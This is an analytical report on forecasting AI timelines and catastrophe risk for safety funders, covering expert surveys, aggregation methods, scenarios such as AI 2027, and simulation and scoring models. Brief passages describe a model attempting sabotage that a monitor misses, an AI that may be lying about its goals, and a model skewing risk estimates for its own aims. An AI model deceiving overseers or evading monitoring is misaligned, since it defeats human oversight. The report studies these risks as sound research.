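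According to Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, AI Impacts combined the 1,714 answers to this question by fitting a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to the forecasts. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It also gave a 10% chance by 2027, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). For a funder setting this year's budget, that early chance may matter more than the 2047 date.

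AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The 50% date was now 2042. The answers predate most of the models in the previous sections, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think today.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific numerical predictions and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. In spring 2026, it asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before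 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and each question has published rules for deciding the answer. It has one question about the "first general AI system" and another about a "weakly general" one, whose rules are easier to meet.

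| Forecast | Who answered | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,714 researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Researchers from a sample of 1,580 | The same | 2042 |
| FRI, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | First general AI system | October 2032 |
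| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |

The FRI date looks close to the AI Impacts dates, but it is conditional on arrival before 2100, so the equivalent unconditional date is later. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. This calculation is rough because each figure is a median of many people's answers.

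Nearly all these dates have moved earlier. The date in the AI Impacts forecast was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020 and is now thirty years earlier. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be about as likely to move a date earlier as later, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they reacted too slowly. They may also have met several genuine surprises in a row, and the next revision could move the date later.

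### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, a milestone it calls full automation of labour. The combined forecast in 2023 was 2116, which is 69 years later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
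| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sarma and colleagues read full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But if the question is only whether machines could do every job, there should be no delay, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply can already do every job. AI Impacts finds the size of the gap unclear. Perhaps people imagine things a computer does easily when they think about "tasks", and surgeons and plumbers when they think about "occupations".

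Smaller changes to a question also matter, such as whether an analyst asks for the year by which an event has a 50% chance or for its chance by a given year. Consistent experts would give the same forecast either way, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. That is more than the change between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Repeating identical questions, as AI Impacts does, therefore gives better evidence about which way expert opinion is moving than about when the event will happen.

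### Combining answers that disagree

Suppose three experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is 20% and their median is 10%. A third method converts each probability *p* to odds, *p / (1 − p)*, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back:

*odds = (1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.104*

*p = 0.104 / 1.104 = 9.4%*

The next table shows what happens to each result when one expert becomes more extreme.

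| Rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | Lowest falls to 0.01% | Highest rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 2.2% | 18% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the experts has the right probability and the analyst has no idea which. It depends mostly on the highest estimates, so one alarmist can raise it a lot. The median suits an analyst who suspects that extreme answers are mistakes or exaggerations, but it ignores those answers even when they are right.

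The geometric mean of odds averages the experts' log-odds, treating each as a measure of the strength of the evidence. When all the experts learn the same new fact, this method gives the same result whether they update before or after the analyst combines their estimates. If the fact doubles the odds, the result is 17% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 29% if they update before and 34% if they update after. However, a single answer of 0% pulls the geometric result to zero, and some of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered 0%. The analyst has to replace those zeros with an arbitrary small number, and the choice of number can change the result a great deal.

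All three rules give too low an answer if the experts reach the same forecast from separate evidence. Three people who start at 10% and each find independent evidence that doubles the odds will all say 18%. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by eight, which gives 47%. Some analysts therefore push the combined forecast further from the starting point. This is hard to justify for AI, where most experts have read the same papers and seen the same charts.

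A funder who maximises expected benefit and thinks any of the experts could be right should use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, though it hides their disagreement.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024; journal edition 2025). In the 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Using the mean instead of the median would have roughly tripled a funder's estimate of the same programme's expected benefit in 2023, but less than doubled it in 2024.

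The median doubled from 5% to 10%, which makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. The mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have stayed below 10% if slightly fewer had done so.

Other groups give very different answers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that superforecasters and subject experts differ by roughly a factor of ten on such questions. According to IDM, an earlier FRI tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century.

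The MIT panel's figures are higher, but it defines catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the panel's probabilities for 2030, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would exceed 85%. If they overlap almost completely, it could be little more than 21.5%. Nobody can combine the list into one probability without knowing how much the experts thought the risks overlapped.

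No one can check these answers against outcomes. If extinction doesn't happen, forecasts of 10% and 1% will both have been reasonable, and if it does, no one will be left to score them. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to give informed judgments without data to anchor them. They suggest testing parts of a risk model separately and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change. A model that passed these checks would be less fragile, but its overall probability could still be wrong.

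### How much safety work helps

Experts have given even fewer estimates of how effective safety spending is. The MIT study comes closest, because it also gives probabilities that assume cost-effective mitigations. With mitigations, all 24 probabilities fell but stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. The probability for dangerous capabilities started at 21.5% and was one of those five, so the mitigations reduced it by at most 53%. The probability for the AI arms race fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%, a reduction of between 40% and 70%.

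These effects are large, but a funder can't use them directly to set a budget because IDM's account doesn't give the cost of the mitigations. The formula for the value of spending depends on *e(s)*, the share of the risk that a particular budget removes. To estimate it, an analyst would have to ask experts about several budgets, such as $1 billion, $5 billion and $20 billion, and say what each would pay for.

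Asking experts for the risk with and without a programme works badly when the programme's effect is small. The optimistic version of the $5 billion programme in the first section cut a 1% risk to 0.95%, and nobody can judge a catastrophe's probability to that precision. It is easier to ask what share of the risk the programme would remove, or to break the danger into steps. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which experts estimate each step of a scenario and a simulation combines their answers.

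Suppose a disaster requires a model to attempt sabotage (10%), monitoring to miss it (40%) and people to fail to recover (25%). Multiplying these gives a total risk of 1%. If a safety programme improves the monitor so that it misses only 30% of attempts, the risk falls by a quarter, to 0.75%. Engineers can test the monitor on staged attempts, so the experts have to guess less. But the multiplication is correct only if each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A model clever enough to fool the monitor is probably also harder to recover from, and experts who estimate the steps separately may overlook this.

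### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and, say, virology well enough to answer detailed questions about risk. Jackson and colleagues discuss asking language models to play experts instead. Models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and some studies have found that their simulated estimates correlate highly with human ones. Other studies found that the models were biased towards contexts common in their training data and were inconsistent with each other.

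Kauk put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among human researchers in the 2023 survey. If the models were independent experts, their mean of 10.2% would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points.

Many of the models learned from the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, so their answers are far from independent. If the correlation between models is 0.5, then by the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section, 241 answers carry about as much information as two independent ones. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

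One of Kauk's findings is harder to explain as simple repetition. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and expensive models are usually more capable. They might give higher estimates because they assess the danger better, or because they absorbed more of the writing by people who worry about it. Kauk's data can't separate the two explanations.

Jackson and colleagues also object that using an AI model to estimate the danger of AI is circular, because the model is an example of the technology being assessed. A sufficiently capable model might give answers that serve its own aims, and policymakers may distrust even accurate estimates. Models are more useful for listing scenarios, finding gaps in an argument or answering many small questions that someone can later check. Analysts can also score models with Cooke's method, as long as the answers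 to the test questions appeared after the models finished training.

### Objections to expert forecasts

Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts responds to critics that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey method is. If those who didn't reply would have answered 1% on average, the mean across all the invited researchers would still be 2.7%. Selection could therefore account for most of the respondents' 18.3% mean, but a 2.7% risk would still be large enough to matter for a budget.

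The sample probably also has too few researchers from frontier laboratories, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws from. Their staff know about unreleased models but have a financial interest in the answer. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, several of whom gave high probabilities of extinction. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the danger, so he is knowledgeable about the effectiveness of safety work but hardly neutral.

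Excluding everyone with a stake in the answer would leave few people who know the subject. A laboratory executive may gain from making AI sound powerful or safe, while a safety researcher's funding may depend on the danger seeming serious. Analysts can ask experts to disclose their interests, compare groups with opposite interests, and score everyone on the same test questions. A group whose estimates are biased on measurable questions deserves less weight, though an expert could answer those questions honestly and still exaggerate the risk of extinction.

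Shared information is a problem even with disinterested experts. If most of them rely on METR's charts, a funder learns little more from a hundred experts than from ten. Yet Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. Their disagreement must come partly from how they interpret the data. A discussion that brings out those interpretations may be more useful to a funder than surveying more experts.

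Finally, forecasters may mean different things by AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said that AGI already existed and 3.9% said it was impossible. The poll's definition of AGI wasn't precise enough to settle whether today's systems qualify. Metaculus's detailed rules avoid most such disputes, and FRI leaves the decision to a majority of its panel. But even under precise rules, an AI system could meet every condition without being dangerous, or become dangerous while failing one. A funder would do better to ask about the specific ability it fears, such as completing a month-long cyberattack without help, than about AGI.

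## Building scenarios and simulation models

An expert forecast usually covers one event at a time, but a funder also has to prepare for combinations of events. For example, AI research might speed up greatly before governments notice, or AI systems might spread everywhere while progress slows. A scenario describes one such possible future so that planners can test a plan against it. A simulation model does a similar job with equations, which makes it easier to see how much a result depends on each assumption.

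### How planners make a scenario set

Planners start with the decision they face, because it determines which facts about the future matter. Suppose a foundation has $300 million to spend over three years. It could pay for outside monitoring of frontier laboratories, help governments and companies deal with misuse of released systems, or train new safety researchers. Its planners list the forces that could change which option is best, such as chip supply, new laws, relations between the US and China, and how much AI research can be done by AI systems alone.

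They drop the forces that hardly affect the decision and hold the fairly predictable ones constant. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in computing power as one of the more robust signals, so that trend could be the same in every scenario. The remaining forces should be few, important and uncertain. Two from their report suit this example. Takeoff is how quickly AI improves once it matches people on key cognitive tasks, and diffusion is how quickly the economy and society absorb what AI can already do. Combining two speeds for each gives four futures, and the last two columns of the table show one plausible way to fill them in.

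| Future | What happens | Where the money helps most | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid takeoff, slow diffusion | Large gains stay inside the laboratories, where outsiders see little of them | Monitoring laboratories | Unreleased models score far above released ones |
| Rapid takeoff, fast diffusion | Powerful systems spread before safeguards do | Monitoring and misuse | Laboratories release large improvements every few weeks |
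| Gradual takeoff, fast diffusion | Weaker systems are everywhere, and accidents are common but visible | Misuse | Agents run power grids and payment systems |
| Gradual takeoff, slow diffusion | Funders have years to learn | Training researchers | Larger training runs bring smaller gains |

A set of scenarios can also be built on other forces. Sarma and colleagues cite 2025 work at RAND in which Chessen and Chowdhury classify futures by the centralisation of ownership, the primacy of governance and the speed of takeoff. Two values for each force would give eight types of future.

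Larger sets of forces need a consistency check. Six forces with three values each give 729 combinations. If a collapse in AI investment cannot coexist with record training runs, ruling out that pair removes 81 of them. Planners check the other pairs in the same way, then write up a handful of the remaining combinations that have different consequences for the decision.

An early sign helps distinguish between scenarios if it is much more likely in one than in the others. If a sign has a 60% chance of appearing within a year under rapid takeoff and a 20% chance under gradual takeoff, seeing it triples the odds of rapid takeoff relative to gradual takeoff. Planners should choose their signs in advance, because people easily read the news as support for the scenario they already expect.

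These scenarios are exploratory, meaning they have no assigned probabilities. The foundation checks whether its plan would still work in each one. If the plan would fail badly in one scenario, the foundation should either change the plan or have a good argument that the scenario is very unlikely. Without probabilities, however, nobody can calculate an expected benefit, and board members may implicitly treat all four scenarios as equally likely.

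### RAND's case for using forecasts this way

Sarma and colleagues think planners should use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one predicted date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, even if they consider it unlikely, because it is plausible, would have severe consequences and would require a lot of preparation. They don't wait for agreement on its probability. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had, which suggests that the choice of scenario has a large effect.

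Decision-makers have also made little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how a capability trajectory would differ under another investment policy. Safety funders need something close to this, because the effectiveness of spending is a difference between two conditional forecasts.

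They trace expert disagreement to different views on takeoff, diffusion and whether larger versions of today's systems could reach AGI at all. These views combine into a few typical positions.

| Position | Main belief | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Today's methods are enough, with small improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Deep learning needs specific new ideas | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
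| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but adoption is slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

On capability, they expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so the test is whether they also improve on unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems. Sceptics can point to an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Nobody yet knows how well AI-generated text can replace it.

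The speed of diffusion may be the hardest disagreement to settle. Factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into industry-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Slow productivity growth today would be consistent with AI having little economic effect, but also with a large effect that is still in its early years.

One group expects a gradual takeoff with visible warnings, because AI that helps researchers a little will exist before AI that helps them a lot. A second group thinks automated research could compress years of progress into months inside a laboratory. A third thinks shortages of data, hardware or ideas could leave a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against the view that AI has no effect on the pace of progress, but it is consistent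 with all three views of takeoff.

The positions make a useful set of scenarios, but Sarma and colleagues assume that AI investment and progress will largely continue, and do not develop a scenario in which they stagnate. This is a serious omission for a safety funder, because in that scenario money spent in a hurry this year would have bought more if the funder had waited.

### Triggers for changing the plan

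Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to choose observable triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either development would undermine the assumptions behind the slower scenarios.

Both examples need more precise wording. At the latest doubling time, the 50% horizon would grow from GPT-6 Astra's one work week to two in less than four months, but the 80% horizon would reach two work weeks about a year after that if the gap between the horizons stays the same. For the second trigger, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 under human supervision, so someone would have to decide whether "led" counts as "substantially automated".

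The report also warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When a model crosses a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A funder could compromise by committing in advance to a review within, say, 30 days of a trigger, while leaving the outcome of the review open.

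The timing of a response should depend on the problem. Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to start when a model demonstrates a relevant capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have already built the programmes they would need.

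Language models wrote most of the report's prose. RAND discloses that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 produced drafts from human outlines, and that its researchers reviewed and revised them. The researchers found citations to papers that did not exist, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than in the sources. Each co-author then checked every reference. They saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Checking references would not reveal a position that all the models left out, and such an omission would matter particularly in a list of typical expert views.

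### *AI 2027* as a forecast told as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one future in detail, month by month, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The finished scenario has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises.

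The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months. It builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. Each model helps build the next, and the scenario gives a multiplier for how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI. Algorithms account for about half of progress in the scenario, and computing power for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, an algorithm multiplier of *m* multiplies the overall pace by (1 + *m*) / 2. The last column shows this overall figure.

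| Date in the story | Model | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | 2.5 times |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which intensifies its race with the United States. In March, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that OpenBrain's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because the company runs into other bottlenecks and extra coding labour has diminishing returns. In April, the safety team tries to give Agent-3 the right goals but can't tell whether it has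 become more honest or better at lying. By the end of the year, AI surpasses people at every task.

AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder mainly on METR's time horizons. If their growth kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people years. The scenario's date also allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, when AI's effect on research starts to compound. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

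Many readers took 2027 as the year by which the authors thought AGI was more likely than not. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because the range of possible dates extends much further after the most likely year than before it. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

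### Why the whole story is less likely than its parts

A chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable link, and is usually much less probable. If a simplified scenario has five links, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 33% chance.

| Link | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| A company trains a much larger model to do AI research | 80% |
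| The model makes algorithmic progress at least 50% faster | 64% |
| A foreign government steals a later model | 51% |
| AI automates all coding | 41% |
| The company cannot verify its AI's goals but continues anyway | 33% |

A reader who finds every link convincing should still expect the story to go wrong somewhere. Adding dates makes the story far less likely to come true. If each event that happens has a 40% chance of falling in the quarter the story names, the dated version has a probability of about 0.3%. Yet people often find a story easier to believe when vivid details make it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

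The low probability applies only to the exact story. The company in the example could fail to verify its AI's goals even if nothing were stolen. If the theft doesn't affect the other four links, the chance that all four happen is 41%, and other routes to the same outcome would raise the total. Funding a programme to prevent theft might therefore stop the story as written but hardly reduce the danger.

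Multiplying can also give too low an answer if the links share a cause. If progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five links has a 95% chance in a fast world and a 65% chance in a slow one, then each link has an 80% chance on average. Multiplying those averages gives 33%, but the chance of all five is 44%, because fast progress makes them all likely together. Splitting an event into ever more steps, each with a cautious probability, can make almost anything look impossible.

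The *AI 2027* team accept that their story will be wrong in many ways. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures, and the one that seemed most likely to them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through the details produces specific hypotheses. The team aimed to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail.

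They also argue that writing out the whole picture helped them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let others judge later who was right, which the next section covers. Kokotajlo had used the method before, in a 2021 scenario that got many things wrong but predicted AI that reasons step by step, US controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. These are decent reasons to write scenarios, but they don't justify basing a budget on one, since a plan that suits one scenario may do poorly in the many possible futures that differ from it.

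### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the same group replaced the forecasting models behind the story with a single simulation, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main inputs are the leading company's computing power and research staff, neither of which can keep growing at its present rate forever. The model combines computing power with better software in one quantity, effective compute:

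*effective compute = training compute × software efficiency*

The first stage predicts when AI will become an automated coder, able to replace a company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time horizons as effective compute grows, until they reach the length the forecaster thinks is enough for an automated coder. By default, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, on the reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length.

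The second stage concerns research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. An automated coder carries out experiments faster, but the company still has limited computing power to run them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to better software. Better software raises effective compute and produces AI with even better taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all AI research on its own. The third stage continues from there to superintelligence.

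As in the earlier growth model, this feedback accelerates only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If the first doubling of AI's contribution to research takes time *T*, and each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, then

*time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)*

If *T* is six months, five doublings take 17 months when *r* is 0.7, the ratio in the old *AI 2027* model. They take 45 months when *r* is 1.2, as in the new model's median case if taste is the only thing improving. However, *r* is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, which draw parameter values at random from ranges the forecaster chose. Growing computing power and better coding also make the full model faster than this calculation suggests.

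With Lifland's parameters, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 in his overall forecast, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. The model's chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year was 26%, which he raised to 30%. Kokotajlo kept the model's median for his own parameters, which was about three years earlier than Lifland's, but widened the range on both sides.

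The new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with comparable settings. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, because the old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, and treating computing power for experiments as a constraint adds one more. The last year comes from new parameter values, with only 0.6 years of it due to measured 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. The forecast therefore moved mostly because the team changed its equations, which illustrates deep uncertainty about the model itself.

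Its weakest point is the assumption that horizon doublings get easier. By the formula above, fifteen doublings would raise a five-hour horizon to about 80 work years. If every doubling takes four months, that requires five years. If the first takes four months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, it requires less than three years, and if each is 10% longer, more than ten. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues that changing this one parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. METR's rival model relies more directly on how much AI speeds up research. It does not separate coding from research taste, so it does not predict what happens after research is automated.

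Kokotajlo largely agrees about the evidence. He is nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend and would prefer regular studies of how much AI speeds up coding. With his own parameters, assuming that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster constant doubling time of about four months brings the date forward to 2030. Anyone using the model should therefore run it with several trends and report each result.

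### GATE and the economics of automation

The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power and staff as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a simulation designed to explain investment as well, by linking AI development to the whole economy. The simulation has three modules that form a loop.

The AI development module converts money into effective compute. Investment buys chips and data centres and pays for research that improves hardware and software. Expanding too quickly raises costs, and physical limits eventually restrict hardware efficiency.

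In the automation module, more effective compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and more for running AI increases the number of "digital workers" available for those tasks. The third module calculates the economy's output from human workers, AI and capital. Some of that output goes back into AI, and the loop repeats.

Users of GATE can change how easily AI substitutes for people, how much computing power full automation needs, the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly and the limits on hardware. They can also add uncertainty about AI progress, which tends to reduce investment, or assume that investors ignore some of the wider benefits of research. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE predicts AGI in 2034 with median parameters.

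The assumption about displaced workers can greatly change a model's results. GATE offers two extremes, in which these workers either move smoothly to the tasks that AI can't do or leave the labour force for good. The effect is easier to see in a much simpler economy, where people are the only scarce input and every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, output doubles. At 90% automation, it rises tenfold. If the displaced workers leave instead, output doesn't rise at all, because the remaining tasks still have the same number of workers. GATE allows more substitution, so its results should differ less sharply between the two extremes.

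The computing power needed for full automation matters just as much for timing. Sarma and colleagues note that comparable models use estimates of the human brain's computing capacity, which vary by orders of magnitude. Training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold annual growth, a requirement 1,000 times larger delays full automation by more than four years, unless better algorithms make up some of the difference. The delay also slows the economic growth that pays for more chips, and so delays automation further.

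GATE leaves out shortages of data, new kinds of tasks and productivity growth unrelated to AI. It also assumes that a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. The simulated investment is therefore the best for the economy under these assumptions, and real competing companies may invest more or less.

For valuing safety spending, GATE's larger gap is that none of its three modules includes a catastrophe. A planner who sees only the benefits of automation will always want it sooner. A funder could still use GATE's simulated paths to estimate how much time is available for safety research, or how much richer the economy will be when the danger arrives. The funder would have to add the probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of spending separately, and let both change along each path.

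## Checking forecasts against what happened

Many of the forecasts made in 2025, and a few from 2022 and 2026, can now be checked. A funder choosing between a trend line, an expert panel and a simulation would like to know which has been most accurate. Finding out requires a rule for scoring forecasts against outcomes, and enough outcomes to separate skill from luck. Statisticians developed good scoring rules long ago, but AI forecasters still have few outcomes to apply them to.

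### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

*Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²*

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast probability of event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are again better, and always answering 50% scores 0.69.

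In a survey, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with the outcomes. One group of questions was about whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its models in several areas. The scores below are for the median answer, treated as if it came from a single forecaster.

| Area | Median forecast of a rise | Outcome | Brier | Log |
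|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Rose | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Rose | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Rose | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Average | | | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The median forecaster did slightly worse than a coin flip on both scores, mostly because of the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year.

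Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The rules differ most for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score suits forecasts of catastrophe better, since a funder who used 0.01% instead of 1% would undervalue a safety programme a hundredfold.

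### Scoring quantities

The simplest check on forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's best benchmark score, is interval coverage. About 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the true value. But a forecaster can pass this test by making most intervals too wide to be useful and letting a few miss.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution:

*CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx*

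*F(x)* is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most *x*, and *S(x)* is 0 if *x* is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. The score has the same units as the quantity, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. The next table shows the scores for four invented forecasts of the highest Epoch Capabilities Index value in September 2026. The actual value was 167.

| Forecast | CRPS |
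|---|---|
| Bell curve centred on 166, standard deviation 2 | 0.7 points |
| The single number 166 | 1.0 |
| Bell curve centred on 166, standard deviation 8 | 1.9 |
| Bell curve centred on 160, standard deviation 2 | 5.9 |

The second bell curve has the right centre but does worse than the bare number because it is so vague.

A score means little until there is something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a naive forecast, either that nothing will change or that the past trend will continue:

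*skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / naive forecast's score)*

A skill of zero means that the forecaster's effort added nothing, and a negative skill means that the naive forecast was better.

### How little one outcome shows

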